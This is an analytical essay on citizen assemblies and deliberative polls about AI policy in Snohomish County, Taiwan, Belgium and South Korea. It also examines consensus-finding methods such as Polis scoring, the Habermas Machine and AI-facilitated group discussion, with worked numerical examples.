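On the last day, members edited the proposals and voted anonymously on their phones. A proposal needed 80 per cent support to pass. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 passed. The report also included proposals with between 50 and 80 per cent support, labelled "broad support".

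With 29 people voting, a proposal needed at least 24 votes to reach 80 per cent. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, received 23 votes, or 79 per cent. It failed by one vote, so a single dropout could have changed the result.

The one proposal that passed unanimously would allow the county to use AI only when it is the best solution, considering the scale of the problem and the tool's accuracy and accountability. Seven others received over 95 per cent, so at most one member withheld support from each. One of these would require an employee to check any algorithmic result that harms a resident, and to offer a way to appeal. This closely matches the members' question to Hleileh about systems being wrong in particular cases.

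The assembly also wanted humans to make all final decisions. It called for a legal remedy for residents whose data leaks and regular audits based on each system's risk. It proposed a human oversight board of independent technical experts, residents and county employees, partly because new problems would arise after the assembly had finished.

The council had not promised to adopt anything. The Everett Herald said in January that the council was expected to explain, after public hearings, which proposals it would or would not implement and why. Jared Mead, the other councillor behind the assembly, said in June that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. The council formally recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). By early December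 the county did not seem to have published a point-by-point reply.

### Linking a small group to an online audience

Even a successful assembly educates very few people. The 29 members spent about 40 hours each on the subject, while most of the county's other residents probably never heard an expert or compared the arguments. Canada's Gen(Z)AI youth forums offer a model for narrowing this gap. They connect a small group of deliberating young people with a wider audience online.

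Before the experts speak, people online can send in questions and experiences that the small group lacks, such as a student's account of being falsely flagged by AI-detection software. They can watch the same briefings and check whether the organisers treated each side fairly. Later, they can comment on draft recommendations while the members can still change them.

The forum members and the online viewers should not vote together. Suppose 30 young people spend several days discussing whether chatbots should verify users' ages, and 20 support it after hearing about the privacy risks. If 5,000 viewers then click "no" in an online poll, a combined count would override the members' conclusion, although the viewers selected themselves and may not have heard the evidence. The organisers should publish the results separately and ask the members to answer the best online objections. A youth forum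 still represents one generation at most, so a government would also need to hear from older people, who would have to prove their age too.

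## What citizens concluded in Taiwan, Belgium and South Korea

The Snohomish assembly wrote rules for software in county offices. The governments of Taiwan, Belgium and South Korea have put wider questions to randomly selected citizens. Taiwan asked about AI and false information, Belgium asked about the future of AI in Europe, and South Korea asked how to share the gains and losses that AI brings.

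| | Taiwan | Belgium | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 23 March 2024 | February to April 2024 | September 2026 |
| Who commissioned it | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Foreign ministry, for the country's EU presidency | Presidential Committee for Basic Society |
| Main question | How should large platforms use AI to keep information reliable? | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should European governments and companies focus on? | What should a "basic society" look like in the AI era? |
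| Recruitment | 200,000 text messages, 1,760 valid replies | 16,200 letters, 1,170 replies | Random telephone dialling |
| Participants | 447 | 60 | 200, half of them aged 15 to 34 |
| Time | One afternoon online | Six days in person | Ten days of preparation, then two days in person |
| Result | Surveys before and after | Nine "key messages" | Policy proposals due in November |
| What the government did next | Met AI companies and linked the results to a draft fraud law | Presented the messages to Belgian and EU officials | Nothing published by early December 2026 |

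### Taiwan: an afternoon on AI and false information

Taiwan's digital ministry held a deliberative poll, which it called a citizens' assembly. The ministry had opened a centre for testing AI products in December 2023 and wanted the public's views to help set its standards. It commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with Stanford University. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the four topics. The first was whether large platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them. The other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, help users and raise standards, which presupposed that AI was part of the remedy.

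The fullest account is *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal and watched two short videos. They then talked in 44 groups of about ten on a Stanford platform, where software divided up the speaking time. Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts. Of the 447 people who attended, 436 completed both surveys (Liu, 2024, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*).

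Fewer than one in a hundred text messages produced a usable reply. The organisers matched participants to the population by sex, age and region, but 88 per cent had a college degree or higher. To match the workforce, they also wanted about half the group to need a computer or the internet at work, but 93 per cent did. They recruited about 50 participants by inviting the digital industry directly instead of through the random messages. The results therefore reflect the views of educated Taiwanese who are comfortable online, and the group probably included few of the people who might find a deepfake hardest to spot.

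Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted scores of 6 or more as support. It published the final percentages and the changes, so readers can calculate the earlier figures.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for reliable information | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
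| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI does harm | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| AI systems that break the standards should stop operating until reviewed and corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should teach users to recognise sources and AI-generated content | 92.0% | 82.7% | −9.3 |
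| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals. In its summary of the survey, the ministry says attitudes became more cautious but describes only two changes in support, both small increases. It reports the sharp fall in support for disclosing algorithms only in the detailed results and doesn't explain it. Participants may have realised that scammers could study a published algorithm to get round it, or they may have accepted the companies' case for secrecy.

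The size of that fall also depends on the score the ministry chose as the cutoff for support. If 27.5 per cent of participants had lowered their score from 6 to 5 and nobody else had changed theirs, support would have dropped by 27.5 percentage points while the average score fell by less than 0.3. If the ministry had published the average for this proposal, readers could have told whether people turned against disclosure or merely became unsure about it.

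The answers on responsibility are even harder to use. At least 71 per cent of participants must have said both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should. Both can have duties, but only one can have primary responsibility, so the poll did not settle its first topic. The ministry would have learned more from a question that made people choose between the two.

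The share of people who expected AI to benefit their daily lives rose from 67 to 77 per cent, and the share who expected it to harm their daily lives rose from 16 to 35 per cent. Trust in the ministry rose by nine points, to 68 per cent.

### Did the assembly lead to Taiwan's fraud law?

After the assembly, Taiwan's cabinet proposed a Fraudulent Crime Harm Prevention Act, which later became law. The draft barred online advertising platforms from carrying fraudulent advertisements and required a disclosure on any advertisement containing a deepfake of a person. The ministry wrote that the assembly's results would "correspond" to this draft and that the disclosure rule matched public expectations.

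The claimed match is real, since nearly nine in ten participants wanted labels on AI-generated content. But more than nine in ten had wanted them before the discussion began, so an ordinary poll would have given the cabinet the same support. None of the proposals in the survey dealt specifically with fraudulent advertising. A news release from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, comes closest, listing among the outcomes that platforms should help stop "false and fraudulent information".

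Audrey Tang, then digital minister, connects the two much more closely. In Tang's account, the ministry held the assembly in response to deepfake scam advertisements and texted 200,000 numbers to ask what to do. People sent in ideas, and the 447 participants, "statistically the same as the wider polity", each had to persuade the nine others at their table before an idea could go further.

The ministry's own report supports little of this. The organisers wrote the proposals in advance, participants rated them individually in a survey, and the groups' submissions were questions for the experts. The participants were also far better educated than the wider public. Tang may have been simplifying for an audience, and the minister in charge may well know of influence that nobody wrote down. A copy of the bill from before 23 March would help to settle the matter, because if it already contained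 the disclosure rule, the assembly can't have been the source.

The ministry also met international AI companies on 17 April. The companies were positive about submitting their language models to the ministry's testing centre and described their own measures, such as SynthID, Google's technology for marking AI-generated content. The ministry says these measures were already in place or about to be introduced, so they are weak evidence that the public's views changed the companies' behaviour.

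According to Tang, the ministry has since held an assembly on AI in the public sector and now holds one "for every category of AI risk". In its 2024 report, the ministry promised "similar activities" without naming any subjects or dates.

### Belgium: sixty people and nine messages

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, in the first half of 2024. Its foreign ministry used the occasion to convene a citizens' panel on AI and hired three consultancies to run it. The Belgian presidency's 2024 report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, contains the citizens' text and the organisers' account of their methods.

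About 7 per cent of the people who received a letter volunteered, roughly eight times the rate in Taiwan. The organisers had sent half of the letters to people in poorer circumstances, who are less likely to reply, but 47 per cent of members had been in higher education, compared with a target of 41 per cent. The panel met for three weekends, and each member received €320. Only three members dropped out.

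Unusually, the organisers asked the citizens to discuss how AI might develop in the EU but discouraged them from recommending what the EU should do, because they feared specific advice would soon be out of date. They also chose not to cover how AI works, because they saw the citizens' expertise as "social and human, not technological". The citizens started with demonstrations of 15 AI applications, then chose their own themes.

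They produced nine messages:

- Work: AI should help people without replacing them, and the time it saves should go into better work and more human contact.
- Learning: schools should teach children to use AI critically while preserving basic skills, and artists should be paid when AI draws on their work.
- Economy: governments should prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue, and avoid relying on a few dominant companies.
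- Research: Europe should invest more in AI for science and persuade its researchers to stay.
- Environment: developers should take account of the energy, water and materials that AI uses.
- Deepfakes: the EU should treat them as high-risk, since the citizens had been surprised to learn that its AI Act rated them low.
- Europe's position: the EU should invest more, decide faster and defend its values.
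- Global agreements: the EU should lead efforts to agree worldwide rules on AI.
- Human control: people should take part throughout important decisions that use AI and not just approve the result.

On the last day, members voted on whether to include each message in the report. According to Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, they approved the text almost unanimously, "except for 3 minor comments". Some objections were more substantial. One member thought that making polluters pay would mainly punish research, and another asked why AI should be penalised for its energy use when other digital services were not. Voting to include a message was also a weaker commitment than endorsing everything in it. The economic message came with a disclaimer that the panel had not reached a fully developed view, and with a suggestion to hold a separate panel on the subject.

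The organisers measured attitudes at the start and the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

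When surveyed at the end, members almost completely rejected the idea that AI threatened jobs. Yet in their first message they warned of lower pay, rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Perhaps they had come to think that governments could manage these dangers. Quoting only the survey or only the message would misrepresent what the panel believed.

### Whether the organisers steered the Belgian panel

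Petit and Oleart, two researchers who attended all three weekends, are much more critical. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they argue that the panel made policies that technology companies had already shaped appear to have public backing. The panel's first question was about the citizens' view on the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe, which they say ruled out asking whether that development should continue.

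Their strongest evidence concerns the more than 40 experts who took part. Most came from research, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. Participants were highly critical of AI in the early sessions. The organisers told the researchers that this criticism worried them, and they changed the choice of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. In another session, a moderator cut short a participant's comment that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in warfare.

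The rise in trust cannot be attributed simply to people learning more, because the organisers had thought the citizens too negative and acted on that view. They had also opened with useful applications of AI and left out how the technology works, including how it fails.

Petit and Oleart are less convincing about the messages themselves. They describe the economic proposals as dominated by private investment and low taxes, with little attention to environmental effects. But the citizens devoted a whole message to the environment and suggested financial penalties for AI uses that fail an assessment. They also raised the idea of a robot tax and a universal basic income, and called the power of a few mostly non-European companies a danger to democracy. Large technology companies are unlikely to have written such messages. The researchers could also follow only the French-speaking small groups,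 though they found similar arguments in the Dutch-speaking ones.

### How the EU received the messages

The organisers presented the report in Brussels on 25 May 2024. In a speech reposted by Kurzy.cz, a Czech financial website, Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, told the citizens that their messages showed "an ambitious, responsible approach". She said the AI Act went "a long way to guaranteeing the safety and fundamental rights of people". AGE Platform Europe, a network of older people's organisations, quotes her as saying "we should ensure we leave no one behind", one of the panel's own slogans.

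The panel got a warm reception, but it came too late to change much. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, a month before the invitations went out. The citizens' most specific complaint, about the rating of deepfakes, reached Brussels more than five months after that agreement. A press release from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, acknowledges "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the act.

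The organisers' main target was the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which European leaders adopted on 27 June, a month after the presentation. Such an agenda sets broad priorities, so a message like "invest in European AI" fits easily into it, and leaders who already agree can welcome the message without committing to anything new. If the organisers had asked for recommendations, outsiders could now check which ones the EU followed. The citizens seem to have worried that leaders would not act, because they wrote in their introduction that decision makers should now "do their share of the work".

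### South Korea: who gains and who pays

In 2026, South Korea's government chose AI as one of three subjects for a new programme of public deliberation, according to the Korean-language news report *AI·상생·일자리…올해 '숙의공론화' 안건으로 선정* (정, 2026). The Presidential Committee for Basic Society took charge of the deliberation. The aim was to protect people's basic rights as AI spreads and to distribute its benefits evenly. The official agenda covered income security and basic services, jobs, how to fund and redistribute the gains, and access to AI for everyone.

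Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) describes the committee's plan. The organisers selected 200 residents aged 15 or over and gave half the places to people under 35, who will live with AI's effects longest. People under 35 make up much less than half of the population, so the panel's overall percentages would not estimate national opinion unless the organisers weighted the answers. From 9 September, participants studied briefing papers and online lectures and asked experts questions. They met at a Seoul National University campus on 19 and 20 September.

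In October a group of 20 experts and 20 of the citizens was to turn the discussions into policy proposals, due in early November. Final recommendations were to follow by the end of the year. This second stage could solve the Belgian problem of messages too vague to act on. But it also gives experts half the seats, and they may dominate the citizens because they draft policy for a living. Publishing what the 200 concluded in September beside the November proposals would show what the smaller group added or dropped.

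By early December 2026 the committee did not seem to have published either. Other members of the public could submit ideas online until 30 November, several weeks after the proposals were due, so late submissions could influence only the final recommendations or a later round.

The committee said it would identify issues without dividing people into opposing sides. An open discussion lets people raise problems that officials have missed, but it makes it much harder to check whether the government complies. After South Korea's 2017 deliberation on two nuclear reactors, by contrast, everyone could see whether the government followed the verdict. The committee was also set up to bring about a basic society, and its question assumes that such a society is desirable.

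### What a change of opinion proves

The Korean committee also planned to study how participants' views changed. If it only compares answers from before and after, it will have the same problem as the Taiwanese and Belgian organisers: something else may have changed people's minds in the meantime. Belgium's two surveys were eight weeks apart. If newspapers had widely covered an AI system that detects cancer early during that time, trust in AI might have risen even among people who weren't on the panel.

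A control group deals with this. Organisers survey similar people who don't take part, at the same two times, and subtract their change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before).

If trust rose by 1.2 points among participants and by 0.5 in the control group, taking part would account for about 0.7 points of the rise. This estimate depends on the two groups being alike, which is best achieved by drawing both by lottery from the same volunteers. Neither the Taiwanese ministry nor the Belgian organisers reported a control group. Stanford used control groups in October 2025, when it convened 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports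 control groups of 273 and 67 people. The Colorado groups were so small that only a large difference would have been distinguishable from chance.

Chance could easily explain the smaller changes in Taiwan. If 15 per cent of the 436 participants switched between supporting a proposal and not supporting it, in either direction, the margin of error on the change would be about 3.6 points, which is larger than the 2.6-point rise that the ministry highlighted. Even without a control group, chance can be ruled out as the explanation for the 27.5-point fall on algorithms, which is far too large however many people switched.

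Dropouts can't explain much of the Belgian result either. If all 60 members answered the first survey and the three who left had the lowest possible trust in AI, removing those three would have raised the average from 2.6 to only about 2.7. The actual average rose to 3.8. Members' trust in the European institutions slipped slightly over the same period, so they weren't simply giving more favorable answers to everything by the end.

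Something about these events therefore probably changed people's views of AI. A control group would have made that more certain, but it would not have shown whether the cause was the evidence, the conversations or the organisers' choice of speakers. The cause is the more important uncertainty for the Belgian panel.

### Where the panels agreed, and what nobody asked them

Taiwanese and Belgian participants both wanted labels on AI-generated content, penalties for misuse and more public education about AI. The Belgian support for labels is stronger evidence of what citizens want, because the Belgians chose the theme themselves, while Taiwan's organisers had made false information the subject and written a labelling proposal for people to rate. Davies (2024) writes in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* that many of the Belgian panel's nine messages resembled the findings of a People's Panel on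 AI that his organisation had held in November 2023. These similarities suggest that the concerns are widespread, though they could also arise because different organisers invited similar experts.

Discussion moved opinion in different directions. Belgian participants came to trust AI more and worry about it less. Taiwanese participants came to expect both more benefit and more harm from it, and became less sure of nearly every proposed remedy. These results give no good basis for predicting that citizens who study AI will become more favourable to it, or to regulation.

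Taiwan's poll came closest to a practical question on AI safety when it asked whether AI systems that break the standards should stop operating until someone has reviewed them. Support was 83.5 per cent, but the standards concerned reliable information, and the suspension would come after the harm. The Belgians insisted that humans stay responsible for weapons and wanted global agreements, including basic rules for AI in armed conflict, but worried that such agreements might slow Europe down and benefit other powers. The panel's introduction includes a member's poem comparing AI to the splitting of the atom, but none of its nine messages deals with AI escaping human control or helping someone to build a biological weapon. South Korea's agenda dealt much more with sharing the gains and losses of AI than with technical safety.

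None of the three governments asked its citizens whether a company should have to pass independent tests before releasing a powerful model, who should be able to stop a release, or how much risk of a catastrophe would justify slowing development. The subjects partly reflect who was asking. Taiwan's digital ministry was worried about deepfakes, Belgium's foreign ministry wanted themes for the country's EU presidency, and a South Korean committee on welfare asked about income and jobs. A government could not fairly cite these panels as public support for its policy on the most capable AI models.

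## Finding agreement: opinion mapping, drafting and voting

Organisers of a public consultation need a way to turn dozens or hundreds of opinions into a position that a government can act on. There are four main ways to do this, and many processes combine them. A facilitator can help the group draft a text, members can vote on proposals, software can look for statements that opposing groups both support, or an AI system can write the text. The choice of method can change what a group endorses, even if its members' opinions stay the same.

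### Drafting by hand and voting with a threshold

In facilitated drafting, the group works on one text. Someone proposes wording, objectors explain what changes they need, and the facilitator revises it until the objections stop or the group agrees to record them. This lets people discover compromises. A member who opposes licences for AI developers might accept them for the five largest companies, which a yes-or-no vote on fixed wording would not reveal. But stubborn members and whoever drafts the text get more influence than quiet members.

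A vote gives everyone equal weight, and its threshold defines what the organisers mean by consensus. The 80 per cent rule in Snohomish was a much lower threshold than the unanimity of a Danish consensus conference. In an assembly of 100 people, blocking a proposal takes 50 people under simple majority rule, 21 under an 80 per cent rule and one under unanimity.

Blocking a proposal keeps the existing rule in place. Suppose 75 of the 100 members want independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful model, and the law doesn't require any. Under an 80 per cent rule the proposal fails, and companies can keep releasing powerful models without them, as the other 25 members wanted. If the law already required tests, the same threshold would make that requirement very hard to repeal. Organisers should therefore publish the level of support for proposals that narrowly fail, as Snohomish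 did.

Members can also pass proposals that a government cannot carry out at the same time. For example, three equal blocs might vote on whether to spend more on AI testing, avoid tax rises and avoid cuts to other services, when the government can't borrow. If each bloc rejects a different proposal, every proposal gets two-thirds support. An 80 per cent threshold would stop this, but five equal blocs could still pass five incompatible proposals with exactly 80 per cent each. In general, if *n* proposals can't all be carried out and no voter supports all of them, their average support cannot exceed (*n* − 1)/*n*. An assembly that passes dozens of recommendations should finish with a vote on the whole package.

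### How Polis works

Polis is the opinion-mapping software that vTaiwan used to consult people about Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works:

1. Organisers introduce the subject and usually write some "seed" statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements, which must be under 140 characters according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, a guide from the non-profit behind the software.
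3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.
4. It reduces the table to two dimensions. With 100 statements, each person's votes are a point in a space of 100 dimensions, which nobody can picture. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants differ most and uses them to draw a flat map. People who vote alike appear close together.
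5. It sorts neighbours on the map into groups. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.
6. It calculates how much each statement appeals to all the groups.

The software does all this without using the meaning of the statements. If an organiser labels one group "pro-safety" and another "pro-innovation", the labels are the organiser's interpretation of a voting pattern.

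For the last step, Polis first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement:

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2).

It then multiplies the results for all the groups. Adding 1 and 2 prevents a handful of votes from counting for too much. A group that hasn't voted on a statement gets a neutral ½, and a group whose only vote is in favour gets ⅔ instead of 1. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. The final score estimates the chance that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree.

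Suppose everyone in a group of 80 and a group of 20 votes on two statements.

| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 72 agree (90%) | 4 agree (20%) | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Statement B | 56 agree (70%) | 14 agree (70%) | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Polis ranks B first, although more people support A.

### When a small group should be able to block

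Ranking B first makes sense if the government wants a policy that both sides can accept. It also makes sense when participants select themselves, because the size of a group may then reflect only how well its supporters organised. If a campaign brought in ten times as many people from the larger group, with the same opinions, overall support for A would rise to 88 per cent, but A's score would stay at about 0.20 as long as the software still found the same two groups.

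The drawback is that the small group gets something close to a veto. Suppose its 20 members work for AI developers, and a statement proposes requiring outside tests of their employers' models. If all 80 other participants agree and all 20 employees disagree, the statement scores about 0.04, while a statement that half of each group supports scores 0.25. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the designers wanted even one small, united group to be able to stop a statement from scoring highly. This protects companies from regulation just as effectively as it protects minorities from hostile majorities. The score is therefore better for choosing what to discuss next than for deciding what the law should be.

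Multiplying the groups' approval rates can rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one that most people in both groups support. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give an example with groups of 70 and 30 and two statements that each have 60 supporters. The first has the support of 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one, which is 60 per cent of each. The second has the support of 30 people in each group, which is 43 per cent of the large group and all of the small one. Multiplying the rates gives 0.36 for the first and 0.43 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

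A similar platform, Remesh, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which is 60 per cent for the first statement and 43 per cent for the second. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how researchers looked for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders might share, using a threshold for this figure as one of two tests. A small group can still block a statement under this rule, but "at least 60 per cent of every group agreed" is much easier for the public to understand than a score of 0.36. Polis scores also shrink as the number of groups grows. A statement with 80 per cent support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from different consultations are not comparable.

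### Unstable groups and missing votes

All these scores depend on how the software or the organisers divide people into groups. Blair and colleagues tested this with data from the 2007 French presidential election, in which voters had marked every candidate they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the widest approval, at 47 per cent, but Polis's method ranked him 11th of 12 candidates for cross-group appeal because of how it had grouped the voters.

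The proposed method divides participants many times instead of once. For each statement, it splits them into those who approve and those who don't, measures how well every other statement appeals to both sides, and averages the results. Both versions of the method ranked Bayrou first.

Missing votes make the problem worse. In the Polis consultations the researchers examined, participants had typically cast only about 15 per cent of the possible votes. When the researchers hid most of the French votes and imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show, its ranking tended to run opposite to the ranking from the full data. Missing votes affected their own measures much less. The problem may be smaller in practice, because the election had a dozen candidates while a consultation can have hundreds of statements. Organisers can check by recalculating the results with different numbers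 of groups and with some votes removed at random, and they should not call a statement a consensus if it drops from first to fortieth.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can find agreement only on statements that someone has already written. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI system that writes new ones. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

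*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that drafts statements for groups, usually of five people. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked them and criticised the winner in private, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

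The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system with a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and is little evidence of how the system would do against a professional mediator. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

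Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, and it grew by about eight points on average. If everyone takes a side, about four people in 100 switched. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. However, an exploratory analysis found similar movement when the human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may have mattered more than the AI.

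The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and had no expert witnesses. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

Most people already had a view on these familiar subjects. AI safety would be a harder test, because the system does not check facts. If all five members wrongly believed that the law already required safety tests, the system could include that mistake in their joint statement.

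### What later tests found

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the original team is more cautious about the system's prospects and writes that it still needs technical, empirical and theoretical advances. The team also explains that the system uses rankings because members could gain influence by exaggerating if it added up how strongly each person felt. The designers still have to choose how to combine the rankings, and they could deliberately give a minority more weight.

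Another Google DeepMind team tested AI in live group chats and found less benefit. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations between charities after a five-minute online chat. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, some chats had an AI facilitator and others had none. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one, mainly because it felt more inclusive. However, speaking time in the transcripts was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points.

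This doesn't refute the 2024 results, because these facilitators joined a fast conversation instead of drafting a statement from considered opinions. But it means a government cannot use participants' satisfaction as proof that an AI mediator was neutral. It should also run some groups without the AI, or with a different one, and compare the groups' decisions.

AI mediation may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This is a serious problem for a consultation on AI policy, because the critics would be the most likely to stay away and those who remained would find it easier to agree. A ministry could avoid this by offering groups with human facilitators and publishing their results separately.

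### Does vague wording win?

A common complaint about consensus is that vague statements win because everyone can read their own meaning into them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this. They measured ambiguity by asking whether a policy would permit or prohibit particular actions. If *x* is the average judgement that the policy permits an action, from 0 to 1, the ambiguity score is

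4*x*(1 − *x*).

This measure is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The researchers averaged it over many actions, using a language model to simulate people with different views.

They applied the measure to four Polis consultations, one on Uber in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Vaguer statements did not reliably win more support across groups. In the Habermas Machine data, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, but hardly won over opponents. The measure is still rough. In the one subject where the researchers compared simulated judgements with those of real people, the two matched only moderately well (a correlation of 0.48).

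So the complaint about vagueness is weaker than it sounds. A bigger problem may be that people readily agree to proposals that require very little. "AI companies should publish an address for reporting faults" is clear, for example, but it would win easily for this reason. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that agreement means more on issues that matter to people.

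### Trade-offs, pressure and seed statements

Voting on one statement at a time also lets people avoid hard choices. In Taiwan's deliberative poll, most participants gave primary responsibility to both the platforms and the government. Similarly, a participant in a Polis consultation can agree both that companies should release AI medical tools sooner and that they should test them for longer.

Another objection is that minorities may give way because they feel pressure to agree. In the main Habermas Machine experiments, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Yet the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight (36 per cent) than their share of the group (29 per cent). A minority can therefore be well represented in the text and still lose members to the majority. Some of those who switched were probably persuaded by good arguments,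 but the figures don't distinguish them from people who just wanted to finish. Writing in private and voting anonymously reduce the pressure but may not remove it.

Some critics reject consensus as a goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to communicate on their own terms, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, since people may endorse it as a fair account of what they still disagree about.

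Yet governments have good reasons to look for agreement. A safety rule that only one party supports may not survive the next election, so companies have less reason to invest in complying with it. Agreement between groups that usually oppose each other also gives a minister some protection against accusations of favouring one side. These benefits depend on the groups agreeing about something that will still matter when the government writes the detailed rules.

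The organisers' seed statements can affect the result because they get votes from the start and help to determine the groups. If 20 seed statements are about deepfakes and one is about dangerous models, the software will mostly group people by their views on deepfakes, then identify statements with support across those groups. Polis partly offsets this by making new statements much more likely to be shown. However, it also shows statements more often if they already have support, and organisers can remove statements they consider off-topic.

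A simple safeguard is to invite groups with opposing views to write equal numbers of seed statements, label them as seeds and publish everything that moderators reject. Who runs the exercise also matters. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) found that the projects shared several assumptions that the teams rarely stated, and suggested that other forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry.

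### Two statements about AI safety

To see how these problems fit together, imagine a consultation on advanced AI with 100 participants. Sixty worry mainly about accidents, and 40 mainly want new tools sooner. They vote on two statements:

- Vague: "Companies should develop powerful AI responsibly."
- Costly: "No company should release its most capable AI until outside testers approve it, even if that means a six-month delay."

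| | Worried about accidents (60) | Want tools sooner (40) | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 57 agree | 38 agree | 95% | 0.87 |
| Costly | 51 agree | 14 agree | 65% | 0.30 |

The vague statement wins easily, but it would be nearly useless to a minister because an AI company and its fiercest critic could both cite it to support their positions. Suppose a company lets its own staff test a model for a week and then releases it. If half of the participants think the vague statement permits this and half don't, its ambiguity score for this case is 1, the maximum. If 95 per cent think the costly statement forbids it, that statement scores only 0.19.

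The statement that specifies a six-month delay is much more informative, provided the organisers report support by group. Even among the 40 people who want new tools sooner, 14 would accept the delay. The organisers can then ask the other 26 what they would accept. If half of them agreed to a two-month limit, with an exception for urgent medical uses, 27 of the 40 would support outside testing in some form. Before calling this a compromise, the organisers would have to check that the worried group still supported the weaker rule.

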